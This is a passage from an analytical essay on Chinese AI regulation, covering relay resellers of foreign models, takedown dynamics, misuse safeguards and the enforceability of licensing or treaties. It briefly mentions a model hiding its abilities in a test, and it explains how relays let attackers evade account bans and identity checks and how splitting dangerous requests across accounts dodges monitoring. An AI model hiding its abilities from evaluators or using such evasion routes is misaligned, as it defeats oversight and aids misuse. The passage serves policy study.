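The ratings of official priority are judgements based on what officials targeted and how severely they punished it. Officials' motives are hard to see from outside. For example, they said the companion rules were meant to prevent emotional dependence, but some people suspect the real aim was to raise the birth rate (Stanciuc, 2026, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*).

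Even if some ratings are wrong, official priorities alone can't explain the pattern. Officials have no obvious reason to tolerate undressing tools, and courts have imprisoned people for selling them, yet the tools stayed on sale. The difficulty of re-entry fits the outcomes better. Services come back where a new operator needs only a listing, a server or a copied file. They seem to come back less often where the operator needs a company and a filing number. The number of actors also depends partly on this difficulty, because a business that is easy to start attracts many people.

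### Stock and flow

A simple model helps explain why takedowns alone have little lasting effect. Suppose *e* new offending services appear each month and each lasts *L* months on average. If *N* services are live, about *N*/*L* of them close in a month. The stock of live services therefore changes by *e* − *N*/*L* each month and settles at *e* × *L*.

Take an invented market in which 100 new services appear each month and last six months on average. The steady stock is 600. Now suppose regulators remove all 600 in one day but change nothing else. After *t* months, the number live is:

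N(t) = eL(1 − exp(−t/L))

About 379 services are live after six months and 519 after twelve. All of them could be new services rather than old ones under new names, because new entrants would refill the market even if every former operator had retired.

The alternatives are to make services close sooner or to reduce the number that open. The next table compares a single complete sweep with two policies, one that permanently halves how long services stay open and one that permanently halves the number that open.

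| Policy | Live at once | After 6 months | After 12 months | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete sweep | 0 | 379 | 519 | 600 |
| Mean lifetime falls to 3 months | 600 | 341 | 305 | 300 |
| New services fall to 50 a month | 600 | 410 | 341 | 300 |

The sweep leaves far fewer services live when it is announced, but within six months more are live than under the policy of shorter lifetimes. Shortening services' lifetimes or reducing the number of new ones lowers the total for as long as the change lasts, while a campaign lowers it only briefly.

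Official removal counts can also miss a fall in the number of live services. In the model's steady market, 100 services open and 100 close each month, whether the average service lasts six months or three. Cutting the average from six months to three would halve the number of live services, but if every closure were a takedown, regulators would eventually report the same monthly removals as before.

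But frequent sweeps can have a lasting effect. If regulators removed every service once a year, an average of about 341 would be live instead of 600. If each sweep missed half the services, the average would be about 461. The CAC began AI campaigns in April 2025 and April 2026, so their combined effect could be larger than either one suggests.

Real markets are less regular than this. A crackdown may deter newcomers, or it may raise prices and attract more of them. Sweeps also tend to catch the easiest services to find, so those that remain may last longer than average.

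The available figures on how long relays last are rough. *AI中转站的生死一梦* (脑极体, 2026), a contributed column on the technology site TMTPost, cites an unnamed security team that revisited a group of relays after six months and found that over 70 percent of their domains no longer opened. If relays close at a constant rate, this implies a mean lifetime of less than five months. Many small relays reportedly take customers' deposits, disappear after one to three months and return under a new domain.

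The column also reports an estimate from people in the trade that 60 to 70 percent of the relays that could be found online had disappeared within three months of May 2026. If relays last two months on average, about 78 percent of any group would close within three months even without a crackdown. If they last five months on average, the figure would be 45 percent. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a real fall in the number of relays or ordinary turnover, and only a count of new relays over the same period could show which occurred.

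### The relay operator's calculation

A relay can be profitable despite such a short lifetime because it costs only 2,000 to 5,000 yuan to open, according to the operator who spoke to China News Weekly. At an assumed profit of 200 yuan (about 28 dollars) a day, the operator recovers that money in 10 to 25 days. A relay that survives for two months brings in 12,000 yuan, leaving 7,000 to 10,000 after the set-up costs. If officials then take it down, the operator loses the website but can open another.

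The assumed profit is reasonable, though not every operator would reach it. The TMTPost column reports that Guapi, the operator whom Shanghai police arrested in May 2026, took in 3,000 yuan in the first month and more than 50,000 a month by the third. Revenue in the first month was only about 100 yuan a day, so a beginner might need much longer to break even. Revenue can also be a poor guide to profit, since Guapi claimed in the closure notice that the relay had not made money.

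Takedowns alone would deter operators only if regulators found most relays within two or three weeks after they open. Even that might not be enough, because an operator who keeps customers' deposits can profit from closing early.

The risk of detention can make the business not worth running. If an operator considers arrest, a fine and a criminal record as bad as losing 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars), a profit of 200 yuan a day, or 73,000 yuan a year, stops being worthwhile once the yearly risk of prosecution exceeds about 15 percent. Someone with a good job and a family might value the loss at several million yuan and give up at a much lower risk.

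Police are unlikely to prosecute 15 percent of relay operators each year, given how many relays there appear to be. But operators act on the risk they perceive, and one arrest led several of Guapi's competitors to close. This fear may fade if no further arrests follow, and it is weaker among operators who live abroad.

If police mostly notice relays once they grow, as users believe, heavy penalties for large relays may give cautious operators a reason to stay small. Enforcement could then replace a few large relays, which police can find, with many small ones that are hardly worth pursuing.

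Some of the best ways to reduce entry don't depend on the police. American companies could make relays more expensive to supply by offering less of the free trial credit that relays use. Cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for relays. Suppliers also directly raise the cost of entry when they refuse to deal with unlicensed resellers, as one began to do in 2026.

### Campaigns that fade and campaigns that recur

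None of this explains why Chinese regulators have not made services close sooner or kept new ones out. They may be unable to, or they may have decided that it isn't worth doing.

China's habit of enforcing rules through campaigns is one possible reason. Van Rooij's *The Campaign Enforcement Style* describes enforcement that alternates between weak and strong periods. In the strong periods, inspections multiply, sanctions toughen, the central authorities watch local officials more closely, and firms have less influence over their regulators. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* describes a similar cycle in anticorruption drives, which begin unpredictably and gradually fade. An operator who expects this pattern can close for a few months and reopen later.

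Despite this weakness, the government uses campaigns to overcome routine and resistance in the bureaucracy, according to Angela Zhang in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. A campaign usually starts with new rules, issued partly to tell every agency what the leadership now wants. Officials respond quickly because their superiors control their careers.

Van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?*, a book on pollution control, treats the harshest measures as a response to weak control over the bureaucracy. Such blunt measures temporarily make it easier for central leaders to monitor, motivate and punish local officials. On this account, a dramatic crackdown may be a sign that the state struggles to enforce its rules in ordinary times.

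Knowing when removed services return would help show whether officials can't keep them offline or choose not to. If services reappear at the height of a campaign, while officials are still searching for them, the officials probably can't keep them offline. If services reappear only after the campaign ends, officials could have suppressed them for longer, but not necessarily permanently, because a local office that moves all its staff onto AI for three months must neglect other work.

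The effects of an enforcement campaign can last when the campaign is made regular. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* uses confidential government data on individual firms to study China's central environmental inspections. Before the inspections, economically influential firms broke more environmental standards than other firms but faced fewer penalties. Once the inspections became regular, these gaps narrowed significantly, even between inspections. The paper contrasts this with one-off campaigns, after which firms tend to revert to their earlier behavior.

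The finding probably applies better to app developers than to relays. Inspectors will find a steel mill in the same place next year, and they can find a registered company with an app in Huawei's store about as easily. If the company expects a campaign every April, it has reason to stay compliant. But a relay operator can change its name, server and domain before the next campaign.

### Platforms as enforcers

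The government also leaves much of the daily enforcement to companies. Chen and Xu argue in *State, Society, and Market* that the state, companies and society jointly produce China's AI rules, which are shaped by commercial and social pressures as well as the state's concern for its own survival. If they are right, platforms do more than carry out the CAC's orders. They would probably enforce a rule eagerly when it suits their business or their users demand it, and otherwise do just enough to satisfy officials.

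Xinhua reported that Shanghai's regulators pushed platforms to audit themselves during the 2026 campaign. An internal audit can cover far more material than a team of inspectors can, but the company decides how thorough the audit is.

Delegating enforcement to a platform fails when sellers can leave it. The TMTPost column describes AI resellers who advertise on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu under coded descriptions and then move customers into private groups. The platform can remove the listing, but by then the customers have already moved, and Xianyu can't close a relay on a foreign server.

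A direct order to a platform helps test whether removed services return because they are tolerated or because they can't be stopped. Tencent's removal of ChatGPT services in February 2023 suggests that it could have acted earlier, and that either Tencent or the regulators had chosen not to. An order covering payments would be a better test. Relays commonly charge customers through WeChat and Alipay, so officials could order both companies to find and close relay accounts. If the trade shrank within weeks, that would suggest it had been tolerated. If operators quickly found other ways to collect money, it would be more likely that officials couldn't stop it. There seems to be no public record of such an order.

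### What local officials gain

Local governments that subsidise AI start-ups have little incentive to let their regulators close them over a missing filing. Angela Zhang cites a 2024 report that at least 17 city governments had promised vouchers to help AI start-ups pay for computing power.

This could explain some patience with app developers, but it is a poor explanation for relays. A relay run by one person brings a city almost no jobs, tax or prestige. (Leading AI laboratories, which bring all three, are a different matter.)

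Money can also push local officials towards harsher enforcement. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025), in the journal China Leadership Monitor, describes how strained local budgets have led to coercive and predatory policing, with authorities exaggerating or inventing fines to replace lost revenue. National leaders have launched a campaign against "profit-seeking law enforcement", including cases in which police pursue businesses outside their own area. A profitable relay with few political connections would be an attractive target, though nothing in the reports of Guapi's arrest suggests that police acted for this reason.

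Researchers could test the local explanation by comparing how different cities treat the same offence. If local officials care most about growth, they should be most lenient with firms that employ many local people, and penalties should rise when inspectors arrive from Beijing. If local offices lack staff or technical skill, large and small firms should escape penalties at similar rates, and a visit from Beijing should change little unless the inspectors bring help.

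Whether a failure to enforce reflects incapacity or choice depends partly on whose perspective one takes. An office in a provincial city may choose to leave a company alone, while the leadership in Beijing is unable to make that office act. Van der Kamp's account of weak control over the bureaucracy fits this situation well. A foreign government that negotiated only with Beijing might not see the problem.

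### Deliberate leniency

Angela Zhang makes the most developed case that leniency is a national policy. Zhang argues that China combines strict control of information with deliberately friendly treatment of the AI industry. The government makes policy for the industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products, so it has little interest in harsh regulation. American restrictions on chip exports make harsh rules even less attractive.

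On this account, the Interim Measures were partly a signal to investors. The CAC's draft would have made companies guarantee that AI output was true and accurate, and given them three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The final text calls for reasonable efforts instead of a guarantee, and drops the deadline. Zhang interprets these changes as evidence that officials who wanted growth had prevailed over those who wanted control.

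Zhang also describes an older example of official silence. For two decades, Chinese internet companies raised foreign money through a contractual structure that arguably defeated the purpose of China's limits on foreign investment. The government neither approved nor prohibited the structure. A draft law in 2015 would have imposed stricter controls, but the final law of 2019 left the subject out, and investors took this as permission to continue. The relay trade may be in a similar position, since the Ministry of State Security did not call for a ban in its June 2026 notice.

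The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot also suggests that officials choose their targets. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) points out that the regulator concentrated on data that may have reached Anthropic, not on Alibaba's larger campaign to copy Claude. If the regulator had wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American models, Alibaba would have been the obvious first target.

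Zhang's argument calls for caution for two reasons. First, Zhang wrote in early 2024 that the new AI laws offered the public little protection, but China has since introduced mandatory labels and restrictions on companion chatbots for minors. Second, leniency may be temporary. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong, and that the state of the economy also affects the decision. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave leaders more confidence while the economy remained weak, so the two influences conflicted for the first time since 2017.

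The second is that a policy of leniency towards useful technology can't explain every service that survives. It fits coding models, which make Chinese programmers more productive, but not undressing tools, which have no comparable benefit and whose sellers risk prison. If both kinds of service return after a crackdown, leniency can't be the whole explanation for either. The survival of undressing tools is the clearest sign among these cases that the government lacks the capacity to enforce its rules, because it is hard to see why anyone in government would want them.

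### How quickly leniency could end

A defender of the Chinese system could reply that selective enforcement is sensible. No regulator can pursue every offender, and closing a relay that helps a programmer correct code does less good than closing one that steals passwords. Vague rules also let officials leave a trade alone while it seems useful and prosecute its largest operators when it becomes a nuisance, without passing a new law.

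China has reversed course quickly before, after years of leniency that some companies had mistaken for a promise. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans, and the next day the authorities halted Ant Group's initial public offering. Within months, banking, competition, data and education regulators were all taking action against technology firms. Singer and Sheehan note that the government also devastated a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

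Zhang expects a similar response if AI risks become clear, because failure to act would damage the government's legitimacy. But Zhang warns that leaders may recognise a danger only when it is too late to reverse. This seriously weakens the case for waiting, particularly for harms that begin with a single release or misuse.

The speed of the 2020 crackdown also depended on its targets. Ant was one company with offices, licences and a famous founder, so the government could stop its share sale with a single decision. It could not close thousands of relays on foreign servers or delete software from private computers that way. Several large relays apparently stopped selling foreign models within a few days at the start of August 2026, but Markovic reported traffic data showing hundreds of relays still in use late that month.

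Leniency can also become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. While officials tolerate relays, suppliers build up stocks of accounts, operators gain experience and programmers come to depend on foreign models. A crackdown that could have kept the trade small in 2023 might only make it more hidden by 2027.

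## Which harms a leaky regime can still contain

Relays may well survive the next crackdown too, but how much this matters depends on what their customers can do with a model. Closing nine relays in ten removes most of the harm if each customer can do only a little, but those left open are still dangerous if a single customer could use a model to shut down a power grid.

### Harms from many users and harms from one

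Emotional dependence on companion chatbots and mass deception by unlabelled AI videos both grow with the number of users. If every user adds about the same amount of harm, cutting use by 90 percent cuts the harm by about 90 percent. A rule against such harms can therefore do a lot of good even though many people get round it.

Harm falls only roughly in proportion to use, because people who get around a rule are rarely typical. Suppose a tenth of a companion app's users account for half the harm, and only they borrow an adult's identity to keep chatting. Use then falls by 90 percent, but harm falls by only half.

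A single capable person or group is enough to carry out a serious cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, considered this kind of danger unlikely but very damaging, and thought containment infeasible once the capabilities had spread.

AI capabilities tend to spread. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of matching any given level of AI performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. A government can watch the few companies able to train the most advanced models. But to keep everyone from getting a particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

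### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose *n* organisations have access to a dangerous model, and each has a probability *p* of letting it reach someone who shouldn't have it. If the leaks are independent, the chance that none occurs is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Organisations with access | Risk of 1% each | Risk of 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
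| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If each organisation has a 1 percent chance of leaking, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 still leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one leak. Cutting it from 100 to 10 lowers that chance to about 10 percent. Removing nine in ten organisations therefore helps much more when there are fewer to begin with.

Real organisations are not independent, because they share contractors, software and habits. For example, there might be a 10 percent chance that all 100 share a flaw. The flaw would give each a 10 percent chance of leaking, and none would leak without it. Each organisation's overall risk would still be 1 percent, but the chance of at least one leak would fall to about 10 percent. If the flaw existed, about ten organisations would leak. When one leak is enough for disaster, correlation lowers the risk for a given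 *p*, although a shared flaw may well also raise *p*.

Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards that an attacker must defeat one after another. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of beating each of three independent safeguards has a 0.1 percent chance of beating all three. If a single service reliably gets the attacker past two of them, the chance rises to 10 percent.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, shows how hard it is to choose *n*. In April 2026 the company gave access to about 50 partners instead of releasing the model publicly. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few members of a private chat group, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, gained access on the day of the announcement. David Lindner, a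 security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each addition made a leak more likely.

Anthropic later added about 150 organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. If we assume that each organisation has a 1 percent chance (*p*) of a leak, going from 50 to 200 organisations raises the chance of at least one leak from 39 to 87 percent. We can't estimate the true *p* from one incident, but a leak on the first day suggests that there are many ways for a leak to happen that a count of partner organisations doesn't include.

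Unauthorized access to a model also doesn't always lead to an attack. The group with access to Mythos reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. It seems to have used a hosted model rather than copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would be impossible after an open release.

### Safeguards as a cost in time

Model providers can reduce misuse without making it impossible. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by how much they slow down a novice with less than 30,000 dollars. In its hypothetical case, the provider trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers to block harmful questions and answers. It also bans repeat offenders and checks identities to make it harder for them to open new accounts.

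To measure the delay, the provider pays a team to get harmful requests answered. Nobody loses an account in this test, but the provider adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned someone. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity check. The central equation is:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here *p* is the chance of success after a given time, *r* is the number of harmful requests made, *Q* is the number the novice could make per day with an unprotected model, and *E(r)* is the time spent evading safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can get ten a day from an unprotected model, which takes 20 days. If evading safeguards adds 60 days, reaching the same chance of success takes 80 days, and anyone who gives up after a month won't reach it.

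Now suppose replacing banned accounts takes up 50 of the 60 days. A relay customer avoids nearly all of that work, because suppliers and operators do it as a business. The project takes about 30 days instead of 80. The model's safeguards still add ten days, but the account bans no longer deter much.

### What a relay hides

Qian makes the same argument without the equation. An account ban works only if it denies someone access, but a relay's suppliers can replace a banned account within hours. An identity check assumes that the person who passed it is the one sending the requests, but behind a relay, the person who passed may be a stranger whom an agent recruited in a poorer country.

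Monitoring for patterns across accounts also becomes less effective. Anthropic's Clio system once found a network of automated accounts generating search engine spam. Qian expects an attacker who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking requests across many accounts to be much harder to detect.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that Qian's report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. This limitation matters more for claims about who sells what than for the argument here, which follows from how relays work.

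Qian goes too far, however, in writing that the relay operator controls inference (the running of the model). A relay that actually provides Claude must forward each request to servers controlled by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners. The model can still refuse, classifiers can still block the answer, and the provider can often read a request without knowing who wrote it.

Providers can sometimes identify the customer as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Although the three had used commercial relay services, Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Relays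 don't hide everything, then, though Anthropic competes with all three companies and outsiders can't check its attributions.

But these campaigns were unusually easy to spot. They averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, and even the smallest involved more than 150,000 exchanges in total. Distillation needs many similar requests, whereas someone planning an attack might need only a few dozen answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

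An attacker also benefits from the ordinary programmers who make up much of the relay market. Their demand keeps relays cheap and easy to find. If relays served only criminals, they would probably be far fewer and much more expensive. The programmers' requests also help hide the attacker's. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

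Geoblocking therefore has a safety drawback, because it pushes many harmless users to the same intermediaries as the few people a provider most needs to identify. Selling directly to identified customers in China would reduce the number of harmless users who go through those intermediaries, but it would also mean serving companies that, in Anthropic's view, an authoritarian government can compel to cooperate. It is far from clear that this would be worthwhile.

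Obstacles to access still expose careless offenders. WeChat and Alipay can link relay payments to real people, and the relay's server handles the full text of customers' requests. Police who seized that server might learn more about a customer than Anthropic could. Identity checks also catch some people. After Anthropic updated its policy on 12 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users had lost accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude.

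### Five ways to respond

The main responses differ in what they require, and in whether they still work when an attacker uses a relay or a downloaded model.

| Response | What it requires | Against a relay customer | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few control points | All large suppliers check their customers | Weak if the relay passes the check | Little effect on small users |
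| Safeguards inside the model | Refusals that withstand skilled attackers | Still work | Users can remove them |
| Staged release | A small trusted group and fast repairs | Works while relays lack access | The delay is over |
| Liability for intermediaries | Operators within reach of the law | Works best on large local relays | Often no intermediary to pursue |
| Defences that assume a leak | Work and money from many institutions | Still work | Still work |

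China's exam-period blocks held because they relied on supervising a few large companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar approach for cloud computing, in which providers would verify customers, record their planned AI projects and log their use. This would suit oversight of very large models, because training them takes a lot of computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes comparing customers' declared uses with business records, but as one layer of enforcement, not the main safeguard against the most determined adversaries.

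Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that relying on a single chokepoint is brittle, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the whole approach. They also expect governments to demand ever wider powers as dangerous models become easier to obtain. Their argument is stronger against trying to keep a capability scarce forever than against a temporary restriction, which they accept could give defenders time to prepare.

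Safeguards inside the model work on every request, whoever sends it. But in May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* acknowledged that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Providers also can't monitor models that users have downloaded, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

### Whether staged release buys enough time

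Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which gave defenders time to adapt before attackers had a comparable model. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates the buffer's length by comparing the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones.

A British test gives a similar result. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights five months later.

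Some defenders used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that it found while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have struggled. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures showing that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to such projects and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches.

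The share of flaws with a known patch had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one had roughly tripled. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from the May group, 61 percent of that group would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

These figures exaggerate the danger somewhat. Some reports were false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without Anthropic noticing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the early data suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The dashboard now gives details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended, which partly answers the criticism. There are still too few people to write patches, and several maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

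Publishing a fix can also create a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In a test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need enough time to deliver updates as well as write them.

### Making intermediaries answerable

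Relay operators could screen their customers' requests if they had a legal reason to. Markovic reports that the latest version of the most common relay software already has a prompt-auditing feature. Liability would also give operators a reason to keep identity records. The one arrest in Shanghai shows that fear of punishment can change suppliers' behavior.

The threat of liability works best on a business with a known owner and something to lose. An AI company's contractor, such as the one linked to the Mythos leak, fits that description much better than a relay operator who can move to another server. Pursuing the software's developer would also achieve little, since others have made more than 8,000 copies of the project. Liability might even backfire if operators deleted incriminating records. There seems to be no study of whether liability reduces misuse through relays.

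### Defences that assume a leak

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that governments should prepare for dangerous AI capabilities as well as try to restrict them. In the model from Clymer and colleagues, such preparation lowers the attacker's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack, but does not lengthen the time needed to evade safeguards. A measure that halves the damage halves the expected harm, whether the attacker used a relay, a leaked account or a downloaded model.

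Biological weapons are the clearest example of a harm that can still be contained, because an attacker needs more than information. *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that someone with a design for a virus still needs a laboratory to make it, and suggests guarding the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. Screening still depends on a control point, but that point is physical and remains useful however widely AI models spread. However, suppliers outside the scheme may not screen at all.

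*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes resilience as especially important where prevention is difficult. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested", so the case for these defences rests more on reasoning than on results. Toner also concedes that they could fail if rapid AI progress produces several new threats within a few years.

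Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for much of the neglect of resilience. A government can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. The places they consider under-defended include schools, hospitals and small government offices, few of which can afford a security team like the one that fixed Firefox.

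## Licensing and treaties that would rely on Chinese enforcement

Governments would depend less on defences against misuse if they could limit who builds the most dangerous models. Several proposals would do this through licences or a treaty. Some of the world's leading developers are in China, so these proposals need Chinese officials to enforce the rules, or some way for outsiders to check compliance.

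China's failure to stop people reselling ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean it would fail to enforce AI licensing or a treaty. A reseller needs only a listing or a rented server, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. But Chinese officials have tolerated breaches that help the country's AI industry, and a treaty would restrain the companies they most want to succeed.

### A Narrow Path and its licences

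*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence (AI vastly more powerful than humans) for 20 years. It begins with national laws and regulators. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Scientists would work on transformative AI that humans can control only after those institutions were in place.

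The regulators would be independent and powerful. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, they can revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue offenders through the criminal courts. They would issue three licences:

- **Training**, for developers who use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model.
- **Computing**, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second.
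- **Application**, for developers who build products on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they don't make it significantly more capable.

The plan also has outright limits, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives as 10^27 operations for a training run and 10^19 operations per second for computing capacity.

China's consumer rules suggest that compliance would differ between the two licences. The application licence closely resembles the CAC's local registration for products built on a listed model, so many small developers would probably skip it. The training licence would cover a handful of large companies, like the ones that filter political answers.

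The computing licence falls in between. Its threshold is equivalent to only about 100 H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform up to roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide have enough power to run that many. Most of them presumably contain few AI chips, but a regulator would have to find out which ones reach the threshold.

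### Where Chinese enforcement could fail

Critics who have compared the plan with how China is governed see four weak points, one of which is its reliance on an independent regulator. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so a company with powerful friends could persuade them to overlook an under-reported training run or accept a test in which a model had hidden its abilities. The critics' main example is from 2020, when regulators halted Ant Group's share sale under pressure from the leadership. The case shows that regulators lack independence, but also that they can be very strict when the leadership wants them to be, so they could still enforce a treaty for as long as Beijing supported it.

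Local officials are another weak point, because they gain from growth and prestige and may protect a successful AI company in their city. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong reportedly protected their industries similarly in the early years of China's 2013–2017 clean-air plan, by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. According to the critics, this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

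The research on central inspections described earlier supports part of this account, since influential firms lost some of their advantage once inspections became regular. But it measured how officials treated firms, not whether pollution readings became accurate. It also covered factories across the country, whereas Beijing could station inspectors permanently at a few leading AI companies. Local officials' control of the monitors is more worrying for a treaty. If a city government also supplied the figures on a data centre's use, even sincere national leaders could unknowingly pass on false ones.

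The plan also relies on companies to police themselves, and Chinese firms often have weak internal oversight. The shopping company Pinduoduo, for example, released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect excessive data and interfere with rivals. This is good evidence about one company, but it doesn't show that Chinese AI developers are worse than American ones. The critics also imagine a laboratory that trains several models below the licensing threshold and merges them into a much stronger one. Merging models doesn't simply add up their abilities, so splitting one large training run among several undeclared sites is probably a more realistic way to evade licensing.

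Finally, China's leaders might abandon the treaty. States have often left arms agreements that no longer suited them. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The critics expect China to be more tempted to leave as it becomes able to make its own advanced chips and has less to lose from sanctions.

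That point still looks some way off. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But China's dependence on foreign chips gives Beijing a reason to comply only if compliance brings better access to them. Current American export controls deny China many of the best chips anyway.

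### Few companies, and a nuclear precedent

Defenders of a treaty can reply that the most capable models are much easier to supervise than consumer apps. Few companies can train them, the data centres are large, and a company that lost one couldn't open another the next day under a new name. The Chinese government also enforces rules well when it cares enough, as political filtering shows.

However, political filtering protects the Party's own power, while limits on training would hold back an industry that the Party wants to see lead the world. Forbidden chatbot answers are also easy to spot, but the size of a training run is hard to judge from outside the data centre. The consumer cases therefore suggest that Beijing could make its leading AI companies obey, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would want to.

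Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese authorities, none of which is independent of the Party. Competent officials and outside inspectors have partly made up for this lack of independence. The IAEA also provides equipment and training. If an AI treaty did the same, outsiders could observe local officials without openly accusing them of cheating.

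But the precedent covers less than a treaty on frontier AI would need. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so its safeguards agreement is voluntary and applies only to civilian facilities that it has offered for inspection. An AI treaty would also have to establish that there were no secret sites. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under a US–Soviet missile treaty, for example, they distinguished types of missile by the neutrons each type gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, however, that nobody has an equally accepted way of detecting a harmful ability inside an AI model.

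### What Beijing's rules and statements reveal

Some people took China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to slow AI down. Sceptics replied that the rules were about domestic stability, and that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting to give up nuclear weapons. They also argued that China wanted to win the AI race and would distrust calls for restraint from Americans who were trying to cut off its supply of chips.

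Others objected that the sceptics had offered almost no evidence from China, such as Chinese newspaper articles. They also argued that domestic regulation must be at least some sign of interest, and that many senior Chinese leaders trained as engineers and might be more open to technical arguments about risk than Western politicians.

The sceptics seem right that the rules are little evidence of Beijing's willingness to sign a treaty. The registration standard's 31 risks include subversion and copyright infringement, and a government can want to control those while racing to build the strongest models. But the rules do affect China's ability to carry out a treaty, because its officials now have experience testing models before release and handling confidential filings. They would still need different skills to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

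Beijing's international proposals are also ambiguous. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global AI cooperation organisation, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. These show an interest in shaping international rules, which is easier to accept than foreign inspectors. There seems to be no public Chinese commitment to let inspectors examine the country's AI data centres or training runs. (It would be wrong to treat this as a uniquely Chinese obstacle, since the United States hasn't agreed to such inspections either.)

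### Smuggled chips

Most treaty proposals rely on controlling chips, because a few companies make the best ones and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are several years of evidence on how well chip controls work.

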